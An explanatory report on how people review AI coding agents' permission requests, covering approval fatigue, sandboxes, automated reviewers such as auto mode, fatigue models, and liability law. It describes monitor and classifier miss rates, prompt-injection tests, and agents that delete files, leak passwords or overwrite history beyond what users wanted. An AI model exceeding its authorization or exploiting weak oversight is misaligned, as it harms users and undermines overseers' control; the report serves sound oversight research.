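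Of the developers who were aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't make developers careless. Those who approve freely may see more go wrong, and because the survey was taken at one time, it isn't clear which came first. But the result gives little support to the idea that warning developers about past incidents will make them read requests.

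Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful people inspect more diffs.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked more directly how people handle each request. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

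| Survey response | Share |
|---|---|
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Checks which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Focuses on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Others blamed deadlines, or relaxed because the agent was working in an isolated environment. Only the first reason sounds like habituation. An isolated environment is a good reason to read less, and a deadline would make people read less even if the request were new to them.

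These answers depend heavily on the question. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues also suspect that more than a third have become less careful, since people may not notice the change in themselves. Three-quarters said they checked deletions and similar requests more carefully, but a developer can do that only after reading enough of a request to see that it is a deletion.

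### Requests that don't show the effect

Reading the whole request may not be enough either. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them. They judged that the user's review had contributed to 105 of these. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. (A few reports fell into both groups.)

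An uninformative request names a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. Some commands are hard to interpret even when shown in full, because the agent has packed several steps into one long line. The proposal that Grigorev approved was uninformative in the same way.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative requests drive users to allow everything. Their counts suggest that missing requests did more damage than badly worded ones, though one may lead to the other. Neither count shows how often careless approval causes harm, because people choose which incidents to report. Someone who loses files after approving a clear request has little reason to report it.

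Requests would be more informative if they showed which files the agent is about to change and whether the user can restore them. Wu and colleagues propose testing whether requests that preview an action's effects lead to better decisions, not just more confidence.

### Sandboxes

Agent makers have mostly tried to reduce the number of requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and finds large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the findings, commercial agents often make people choose between burdensome requests and automated decisions they can't easily inspect.

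A sandbox is an isolated area where an agent can work freely but can't reach the rest of the computer or the network without permission. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. At that rate, the developer who receives forty requests an hour would receive about six. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevents or how carefully people answer the remaining requests.

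It is hard to decide what a sandbox should allow. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox was too strict for legitimate work, too loose to prevent harm, or both. Some sandboxes stopped agents from running tests or building the project. The software then offered to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off. Inside the sandbox, an agent could still delete the project's files or leak any password the sandbox contained. Anthropic calls its sandbox safe but says it takes a lot of upkeep, because the user has to configure each new capability.

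### Plan approval

Agents can also ask less often by seeking approval for a plan before the work begins. The 39% rejection rate shows that people don't approve everything a coding agent proposes, but it doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe plans, because a developer may reject a safe plan that solves the wrong problem.

The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests this is common. When developers stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers know what they want built, so they can judge a plan against that without working out what each command does.

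Plan approval may therefore be a good check on whether the agent has understood its task, but a weaker check on whether individual steps are dangerous, since the plan may not mention them. People also see far fewer plans than requests. If an agent presented a plan every five minutes, the rejection rate might fall even if the plans got no better.

### Automated review

Automated review replaces the person with a model. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. As Anthropic described it in March, an action passes through up to three checks:

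1. **Rules:** The system allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project, which the user can review and reverse. It also follows the user's own rules, except those broad enough to allow almost any command.
2. **Fast filter:** A model answers yes or no to whether it should block the action, and leans towards blocking.
3. **Slower check:** If the filter objects, the model examines the same action again and reasons about it before deciding.

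The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions herself.

In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the slower check cut this to 0.4%. But the complete system allowed about nine of 52 actions (17%) in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or somebody had reported it later, so the sample excludes any that nobody noticed.

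In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had authorized. For instance, an agent told to tidy up a proposed code change might overwrite the project's history, and the classifier might treat the instruction as permission to do so. The user would know whether she had meant to allow that. Anthropic says that auto mode is much safer than no checks but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

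Anthropic has also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign people to either mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in all sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode, that mode would look safer than it was.

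Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research found that auto mode missed 12% of a set of synthetic attacks, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models it tested in auto mode. However, recent Claude models with no permission checks followed the hidden instructions only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. In OpenAI's Codex, automated review cut successful attacks on one model from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the review system.

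On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again on several plans. The safety figures above come from Claude Code, but an assistant that handles email or documents may fail in other ways, and many of its mistakes will be harder to reverse than an edit to a file under version control.

### Checking effects instead of commands

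Like a person, a reviewer that judges an action by its text can miss harm that the text doesn't reveal. Willison gives the example of a project whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a tool that secretly sends data elsewhere. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

An alternative is to run the command first and judge the result. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper applies the changes to the real workspace. Otherwise, it discards them. On tasks where the harmful behaviour was hidden inside a tool, Caper allowed a harmful outcome in 7.8% of cases, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six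 existing systems. It blocked 1% of matching safe tasks. Caper's developers also built these tasks, which may favour their design, but Caper also had the lowest rate of harmful outcomes on a second benchmark, at 6.7% compared with at least 14.8% for the other systems.

Zhong and colleagues take a similar approach but leave the final decision to the user. Their file system, YoloFS, holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. While the agent works, YoloFS requests approval only for access to sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the task, so only the user's final review could stop them. That review shows which files changed, which a command often doesn't, but the user may have hundreds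 of changes to read at once and can still accept them all without looking.

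## Models of how often an agent should ask

An agent can ask its user to approve every step or let her review everything at the end, and researchers have built models to find a good point between the two. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) schedule checks to minimize the time a task takes, and assume that the user notices every error when she checks. In other models, she catches a smaller share of dangers as requests accumulate, so asking more often can let more of them through.

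### Scheduling checks to save time

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each, such as planning a trip or editing an image. People usually dealt with an agent's mistake in the same four stages:

1. **Confirmation:** the user compares the result with what she wanted.
2. **Diagnosis:** if it is wrong, she goes through the agent's steps in order until she finds the first mistake.
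3. **Correction:** she tells the agent what to do instead.
4. **Redoing:** the agent repeats that step and the ones after it.

More frequent checks increase the time spent on confirmation, but they make each mistake easier to find and leave less work to redo. These checks cover steps the agent has already taken, unlike approval requests.

Suppose the user has verified the first *i* steps and will next check after step *j*. The expected remaining time starts with the time for that check. If every step since the last check was right, she then needs the expected time for the rest of the task. If step *m* was the first to go wrong, she has to find and correct it, the agent has to redo steps *m* to *j*, and the task continues from the last good step, *m* − 1. In symbols:

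*T*(*i*, *j*) = *a* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*)*b* + *e* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*g* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *P* is the chance that all these steps succeed, and *F*(*m*) is the chance that step *m* is the first to fail. A check takes time *a*, inspecting one step takes *b*, a correction takes *e* and redoing one step takes *g*. The full model lets these times vary from step to step. *V*(*i*) is the smallest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all choices of *j*, so it is the expected time left under the best schedule. The algorithm starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards.

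### A five-step example

In Zhou and colleagues' example, an agent has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. A check, an inspection of one step and a repeat of one step each take one unit of time. The researchers leave out correction time because it doesn't affect the best schedule, since the user has to correct every error no matter when she finds it.

Consider a first check after step 2, which itself takes one unit. There are three possible results:

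- Both steps are right (49%). The expected time for the rest of the task is 3.2 units.
- Step 1 is wrong (30%). The user inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the task is back where it started.
- Step 1 is right and step 2 is wrong (21%). The user inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and the task continues from step 1 with an expected 5.5 units left.

If *V* is the expected time for the whole task, then:

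*V* = 1 + 0.49 × 3.2 + 0.30 × (3 + *V*) + 0.21 × (3 + 5.5)

This gives about 7.5 units. A first check after step 1 would give 7.8, and one after step 3 would give 8.0. Solving the recursion for every starting point produces this schedule:

| Steps verified so far | Best next check | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| None | After step 2 | 7.5 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| 1 and 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
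| 1 to 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 1 to 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |

If nothing goes wrong, the user checks only after steps 2 and 5. (This matches the published schedule if the paper's "state 1" means the point before step 1.) The first check comes early because the two least reliable steps come first. Checking after every step would take an expected 9.0 units, and checking only at the end would take 9.7.

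The best number of checks depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated 16-step task, the model scheduled a check after nearly every step when each step's chance of success was at most 70%. At 99%, it scheduled a single check at the end, although about 15% of such tasks would contain an error.

That is reasonable if an error only wastes time. But if the agent deletes a database at step 4, a check after step 16 comes too late. Zhou and colleagues recognize this and suggest that future versions could require checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

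### A test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single check at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent in three kinds of task: filling a shopping cart (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps) and playing a cooking game (16 steps). Each person did each kind of task under both schedules, with the mistake in the same position.

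Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the intermediate checks and 265 seconds with one check at the end, a reduction of 13.54%. The saving depended on where the mistake was:

| Position of the mistake | Change in time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Participants said a single check left them unsure where to look for the mistake. With intermediate checks, each confirmation took 38% less time on average, because there were fewer steps to consider.

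The average time saved in ordinary use would probably be smaller, because every task in the timed comparison contained a mistake. Each participant did only one task without mistakes, outside that comparison. At the reliabilities the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have no mistakes, and the extra checks would only add time to those. The researchers based these reliabilities on benchmarks of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and more reliable agents would need fewer checks.

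The comparison shows that some intermediate checks can be better than none, but it doesn't show that people benefit from the exact check positions in the model's schedule. In simulations, that schedule did slightly better than the best of several random schedules, which is expected because the simulations used the same assumptions as the model.

### The user who notices everything

The model assumes that a check always reveals whether the work is right and that diagnosis always finds the first mistake. In the researchers' preliminary study, these assumptions failed in 5 of 40 trials. In two, participants missed a mistake in a hotel booking, partly because it was unclear what counted as wrong. In the other three, they noticed that a cooking task had gone wrong but couldn't find the first mistake.

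A missed error is worse than a wasted check, because in the model every step before a successful check counts as correct. If the user discovers the problem later, she starts her search after the step that caused it. In the five-step example, the chance of an error by the first check is 51%. If she caught only 13.6% of errors, as in the test of approval requests described earlier, about 44% of first attempts would continue with an error in steps marked as verified.

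The two catch rates aren't directly comparable, since Zhou and colleagues' participants had a clear goal and expected mistakes. But a schedule that assumes users check perfectly can't show how many checks a user can handle before she stops reading them.

### Letting the catch rate fall

Research on learning to defer studies whether an AI system should decide a case itself or pass it to a human expert. Most of this work assumes that the expert is equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead makes accuracy depend on how many cases the expert has already handled. Its system, FALCON, decides based on the current case and this workload, and must keep the share of cases it passes on within set limits.

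In their model, the expert improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. After the peak, her accuracy is:

*w* = *b* + (*m* − *b*) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *h*)))

Here *n* is the number of cases she has handled, *m* is her peak accuracy, *b* is the floor, *k* sets how steeply her accuracy declines, and *h* is the point at which she has lost half the difference between the peak and the floor. With one of the paper's sets of example values and a session of 100 cases, the expert starts at 80% accuracy and reaches 95% within three cases. Her accuracy is still about 91% after 25 cases, but falls to 73% after 50 and 54% after 75. A designer who trusted this curve would give her only the hardest cases and try to stop well before the fiftieth.

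FALCON was more accurate than systems that sent the expert the same share of cases but assumed her performance was constant. But these tests used simulated human decisions, with errors generated from the assumed curve. Zhang and colleagues took the curve's general shape from psychological research and did not measure experts at work. They also assume that experts do not recover during a session but recover fully before the next one.

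*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Turan labelled 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and treated 83 as dangerous. Simple rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score, and the system asked a simulated reviewer about every action that scored above a threshold.

Turan's reviewer catches every danger in the first *C* requests. Her catch rate then falls by 0.02 with each request until it reaches 0.2:

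*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every danger up to the 25th request, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th on. More dangers get through without review if the system asks about too few actions, and the reviewer approves more of them if it asks about too many.

| Requests before the decline (*C*) | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangers that pass at that share | Dangers that pass if the system asks about everything |
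|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When Turan assumed a perfect reviewer and penalized missed dangers heavily, the best policy was to ask about almost everything. Asking at a middle rate became best only when he added the decline in the reviewer's performance. He says this result follows from a curve he assumed rather than fitted to data from people.

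The exact percentages also depend on the test set. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly among the 125 requests, then by the formula about 51% of them would get through when the system asks about everything, instead of 57%. The dangerous actions therefore seem to have come relatively late in the sequence, when the simulated reviewer was less reliable. They made up two-thirds of all actions, a far higher share than a developer is likely to see in ordinary work.

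### The hidden cost of one more request

The earlier rule for when to ask weighs the loss a question prevents against the time it takes. If the question also makes the reviewer less careful, so that she catches fewer later dangers, the designer must also count the expected loss from those misses against asking.

Suppose Turan's reviewer is ten requests past her capacity, so her catch rate is 80%, and 30 more requests will follow, each with a 1% chance of being dangerous. Adding one request before them lowers her catch rate for each by 0.02, so on average she catches 30 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.006, fewer dangerous requests. If all dangerous requests are equally harmful, the extra request makes up for this only if its own chance of being dangerous is more than 0.006 / 0.8, or 0.75%. The chance for a request to list a folder is almost certainly lower, so the request would not be worth making even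 if it took no time to answer.

This calculation depends on the slope of the curve at that point in the session. On Turan's curve, an extra request leaves attention to later requests unchanged only if each of them still falls within the reviewer's capacity or is already at the floor. Even a request she answers while fresh brings the decline one request closer. On Zhang and colleagues' curve, an extra request reduces attention most around the middle of the decline. A designer who used the wrong curve could set the wrong limit.

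### Looking for a measured curve

Nobody seems to have published a detailed curve of how catch rates change as people review an agent's actions. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes the closest large dataset, which comes from a browser game. Players approved or refused a coding agent's commands under time pressure, making about 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 games.

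The miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of the game. The approaching deadline seems to explain the rise better than the number of commands does, and the game's author also suggests this. The rise came at the end whether players had answered many commands or few. If the number of commands had caused it, it would probably have begun at about the same count in every group. The pattern resembles Zhang and colleagues' warm-up and decline, but the average game had only about ten commands, and roughly a third of them were threats.

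In Anthropic's seeded test, the catch rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. These two rough figures aren't enough to show whether the decline was gradual or sudden. In Turan's model, a fresh reviewer catches everything and the catch rate never falls below 20%. Both of Anthropic's rates are below that floor.

### Arithmetic with the measured rates

The two rates are enough for an illustration of what fewer requests might achieve. Suppose an agent sends 200 requests in a session and the reviewer catches 17% of dangers in the first 50 and 5% afterwards. If a danger is equally likely to appear anywhere, her average catch rate is:

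(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%

Now suppose a filter examines all 200 actions, lets most proceed and sends only 20 to the reviewer. If those 20 include 89% of the dangers, she stops 89% × 17%, or about 15% of them. The table adds some other possibilities:

| Policy | Requests | Dangers that reach the reviewer | Dangers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 200 | 100% | 8% |
| Ask about the first 50 actions, then stop asking | 50 | 25% | 4% |
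| Use the filter, then ask | 20 | 89% | 15% |
| Use the filter, then ask a reviewer who catches 60% | 20 | 89% | 53% |
| Block whatever the filter flags | 0 | None | 89% |

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The 17% rate applies to all of the first 50 requests, although Anthropic doesn't say exactly what "early" means.
- The filter finds 89% of dangers while flagging only 20 actions. The 89% comes from a classifier that blocked dangerous commands in Anthropic's test and did not pass them to a person.
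- The reviewer is as likely to catch a danger that the filter flagged as any other. In Anthropic's test, people caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 13.6% of all the commands, so this is slightly pessimistic.
- The filter doesn't change how carefully she reads. She might pay more attention because more of the remaining requests are dangerous, or less because she trusts the filter. In Yan's small study, people who saw only flagged actions were no better at refusing unwanted ones.

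Under these assumptions, the filter nearly doubles the share of dangers stopped, but 85% still get through. Reducing the requests from 20 to five wouldn't help, because the reviewer would still catch only 17% of the dangers she sees. Raising that rate to 60%, about what people achieved on Yan's everyday tasks, would help much more than removing more requests.

Simply limiting the number of requests can make things worse. If the agent asks about its first 50 actions and then proceeds without asking, the reviewer never sees three-quarters of the dangers. But a filter that leaves 50 requests or fewer works better than asking about every action, as long as those requests include more than about 47% of the dangers.

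The last row shows that this reviewer approves 83% of the dangerous actions that the filter correctly flags, so blocking every flagged action would be far safer. But in a session with one dangerous action, blocking would also stop about 19 harmless ones, some of which might be essential. The reviewer is useful only if she can tell the harmless actions from the dangerous one and let them proceed.

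Asking less often still saves time. At the earlier example's cost of $1 per request, removing 180 requests would save $180 a session, regardless of any change in the catch rate.

### Measurements for setting a limit

A developer of an agent could rank actions by their expected harm and ask about the worst first. She would stop when the next request prevented less loss than it cost in time and later attention. To find that point, she would need to measure:

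- **The catch rate throughout a session.** She can place one known danger at a random position in each session. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 17% to 5%, she would need about 105 sessions for each of two positions. A curve with ten points could take more than a thousand.
- **The catch rate for different dangers.** Players of the browser game missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as reading stored passwords. They approved one harmful script with an innocent name 64.7% of the time.
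- **Agreement about what is dangerous.** Turan had an AI model judge his 125 actions as three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" one considered 87 safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Human reviewers might disagree less, but a catch rate means little until somebody settles which actions they should refuse.
- **The frequency and cost of dangerous actions.** Seeded tests can't provide this, because the tester chooses how many dangers to add. It requires a careful review of a sample of real actions, including ones that nobody complained about.
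- **The filter's mistakes.** These include dangers that it lets through and harmless actions that it sends to the user.
- **Safe actions that people refuse.** In the game, players blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time.
- **The time people spend on each request.** This should include the time they need to return to their own work.
- **Recovery and the effect of pace.** Both fatigue models count requests but ignore the gaps between them, so forty in ten minutes have the same effect as forty spread over a working day. Habituation usually depends on those gaps.

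Seeded tests can also change what they measure. In Becker and colleagues' visual search tasks, adding targets and giving feedback made people better at finding similar targets. A developer who wants to know the ordinary catch rate should therefore keep the tests rare and delay telling users how they did.

The measurements also need repeating over months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems can erode the skills people need to supervise them. If so, the catch rate at the start of a session could decline even when attention recovers overnight, and a limit based on new users would become too generous.

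Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to recognize fatigue, rotating reviewers and adding deliberate pauses to agents' interfaces. In the illustration above, four reviewers who each handled 50 of the 200 requests would catch 17% of the dangers, while one reviewer handling all 200 would catch 8%. That assumes each new reviewer arrives fresh and understands the task as well as the last. An organization could test this with the same seeded dangers, but a developer working alone can't rotate reviewers.

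## Whether a reflexive approval protects the user or the developer

Suppose the software developer from the opening example has approved the forty-first request without reading it, and her customers' records are gone. The agent's log shows the command, the time and her click on "approve". Her customers want compensation from her, and she wants it from the company that makes the agent. Her click may affect who pays for the loss, but how much it counts depends on the area of law.

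### The argument against too many warnings

Under US law, a product can be defective because its warnings are inadequate or its design is unreasonably dangerous. Manufacturers accused of warning too little sometimes argue that another warning would have made people ignore the rest.

In *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), a teenager had poured cologne over a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned her friend. Maryland's highest court reasoned that a warning would have cost little more than some extra printing on the label. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a federal appeals court also considered the reader's effort. A construction worker burned by propane that had escaped from used cylinders argued that the label should have told him more. The court rejected his claim, noting that each extra item on a label "dilutes the punch of every other item".

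Courts have accepted the risk of giving too many warnings as a reason not to require them for obvious dangers, but not as a general excuse for failing to warn. Luis Liriano, aged 17, lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed its safety guard. In 1998, New York's highest court agreed in his case that too many warnings make people miss the ones about hidden dangers, but held that a manufacturer may still have to warn about the danger of removing a guard. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict for Liriano the next year, reasoning that even someone who knows that grinders are dangerous may not know that guards exist, so a warning could have told him that he had a safer alternative.

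These cases mostly concern many items on one label, while an agent's user sees one kind of message many times. The evidence on habituation supports the dilution argument better for agents, but the argument could also hurt the agent's maker. A customer could argue that the maker weakened its own warning by showing the dangerous command in the same kind of dialog box as forty harmless ones. If the maker had measured how seldom people catch such commands, it would struggle to claim that it couldn't have known.

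### When a warning is not enough

A warning generally doesn't excuse a danger that a reasonable design would have removed. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, adopted this principle in its 1998 *Restatement* on product liability. The earlier version had let sellers assume that people would read and obey a warning.

The Supreme Court of Texas applied the newer principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic was mounting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim, although a label on the tire warned against this. The tire exploded and injured him. The court upheld his compensation because there was evidence that a stronger inner edge on the tire would have prevented the explosion, and other manufacturers already used one.

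By the same reasoning, the maker of an agent that can delete a live database might have to explain why it didn't keep a recoverable copy. The approval request would be evidence that the maker took some care, but it wouldn't settle whether the design was reasonable.

The developer's claim could also run into trouble because American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in product liability cases, and they haven't settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let some product liability claims proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, but that case was about a teenager's suicide and didn't involve approvals. Many states also reduce compensation when the injured person was careless, so approving without reading could lower the developer's award without eliminating it.

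### Assent without reading

American contract law often favors the company when a user clicks through terms without reading them. Courts consider what a person's action would reasonably convey to the other side, not what she was thinking. Someone who clicks "I agree" after clear notice of the terms has usually accepted them, even if she never opened them. Lawyers call this arrangement clickwrap.

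Whether a click binds the user depends partly on how clearly the screen presented the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded a program by clicking a button, but the only mention of the licence was further down the page. The court held that they hadn't agreed to it. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), the same court held that a user had agreed, because an uncluttered registration screen said that creating an account meant accepting the terms. Another appeals court ruled against the fitness company ClassPass in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), partly because its sign-up screens didn't make clear that clicking the buttons meant agreeing to the terms.

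An agent's maker can use such terms to limit its liability or make the user responsible for checking the agent's work, but courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, and the developer's customers never agreed to them. The developer's later click on "approve" is separate from her acceptance of the terms. It is evidence that she authorized one command, but it doesn't by itself release the maker from liability.

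A confirmation screen can protect a company even when nobody reads it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a seller's automated website can cancel the mistaken order if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also report the error promptly and not keep the benefit. If the seller adds a confirmation screen, she generally loses this particular right, even if she clicks through without reading, because she had an opportunity to correct the error.

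### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with the quality of oversight more directly. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The company that provides the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

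- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene or stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires organizations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Approvals from an untrained employee who presses a button all day would therefore be weak evidence of compliance. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and being aware of automation bias doesn't prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues criticize oversight rules for listing what people must be able to do with little attention to whether they can realistically do it at every decision.

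Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, an ordinary coding agent won't count as high-risk merely because it can delete a database.

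A reflexive approval by staff would give a company hardly any protection under EU rules on automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that seriously affect people and rest solely on automated processing. European regulators say in their guidance that a company can't avoid the rule by adding a token human step. In 2023, Uber told Amsterdam's court of appeal that its staff had reviewed its decisions to deactivate drivers it suspected of fraud, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

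### Consent and cookie banners

The GDPR sets a higher standard for consent than American contract law sets for assent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company must be able to prove it. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that users don't consent to cookies by leaving a pre-ticked box ticked. Someone who clicks "accept" without reading has acted, so a company could still show valid consent if it had explained the choice clearly and made refusal a real option.

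A developer's approval gives the agent's maker only limited protection. If the agent sends her customers' personal data to another company, she can't consent for them by clicking "approve".

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, warned in its 2020 guidelines on consent that people stop reading requests when they see too many, a problem it called "click fatigue". It made companies responsible for addressing this. Böhme and Köpsell had found signs of the same problem a decade earlier in a field experiment on consent dialogs.

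In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to reduce the number of cookie banners. Websites would have to let visitors refuse with a single click, and could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. They could count their own visitors without asking for consent. Browsers would eventually pass on each person's choices automatically, though news sites and other media services could still ask. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the changes before they become law.

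The proposal treats repeated asking as a problem in itself, whatever the banner looks like. An agent's developer could similarly store a user's refusal so the agent doesn't keep asking until the user gives in.

### Guidance on agents

No court seems to have decided yet whether an unread approval shifts responsibility for an agent's action. The closest ruling concerns whose permission an agent needs. In March 2026, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary order against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop in a user's Amazon account. She found it likely that the user's permission didn't count as permission from Amazon. An appeals court then paused the order. If her view prevails, even a user's careful approval can't authorize access that only someone else can grant.

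*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, tells businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use breaks the law, even if another company designed it. The CMA compares this with responsibility for an employee. A staff member's approval therefore wouldn't protect the business against claims from its customers, though it might matter in a later dispute with the agent's maker.

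*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends human approval before an agent takes any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary, and they want organizations to assign responsibility for errors in advance. Their recommendations on human approval don't mention fatigue. After an incident in August, ASD (2026) advised individuals to keep a person reviewing and approving an agent's actions, and the available advice doesn't mention fatigue either.

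Singapore's guidance is the most specific about reflexive approval. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Under the framework, requests should be short and make the risk clear, and reviewers may have to write down their reasons for high-risk actions. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default.

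IMDA also tells organizations to audit whether oversight still works. It suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they answer, because few rejections or very fast answers may be signs of rubber-stamping. Like the approval rate, neither measure can show on its own whether reviewers catch dangers. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the measure instead of their judgement. For example, an employee who had to reject 5% of requests could meet the quota by rejecting harmless ones.

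Tencent applies these ideas in its coding agent CodeBuddy, according to one of IMDA's case studies. CodeBuddy reads files without asking but asks before editing them, and each permission to edit lasts for one session. It explains complicated commands in plain language. Users can permanently allow a shell command within a project, but CodeBuddy asks again if a later command of the same kind looks suspicious. The case study doesn't report whether people catch more dangerous commands as a result.

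### The moral crumple zone

Even where an approval has no legal effect, it can influence whom people blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame, which protects the system and its maker.

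One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the control room's design had misled the operators. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, whose crew had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

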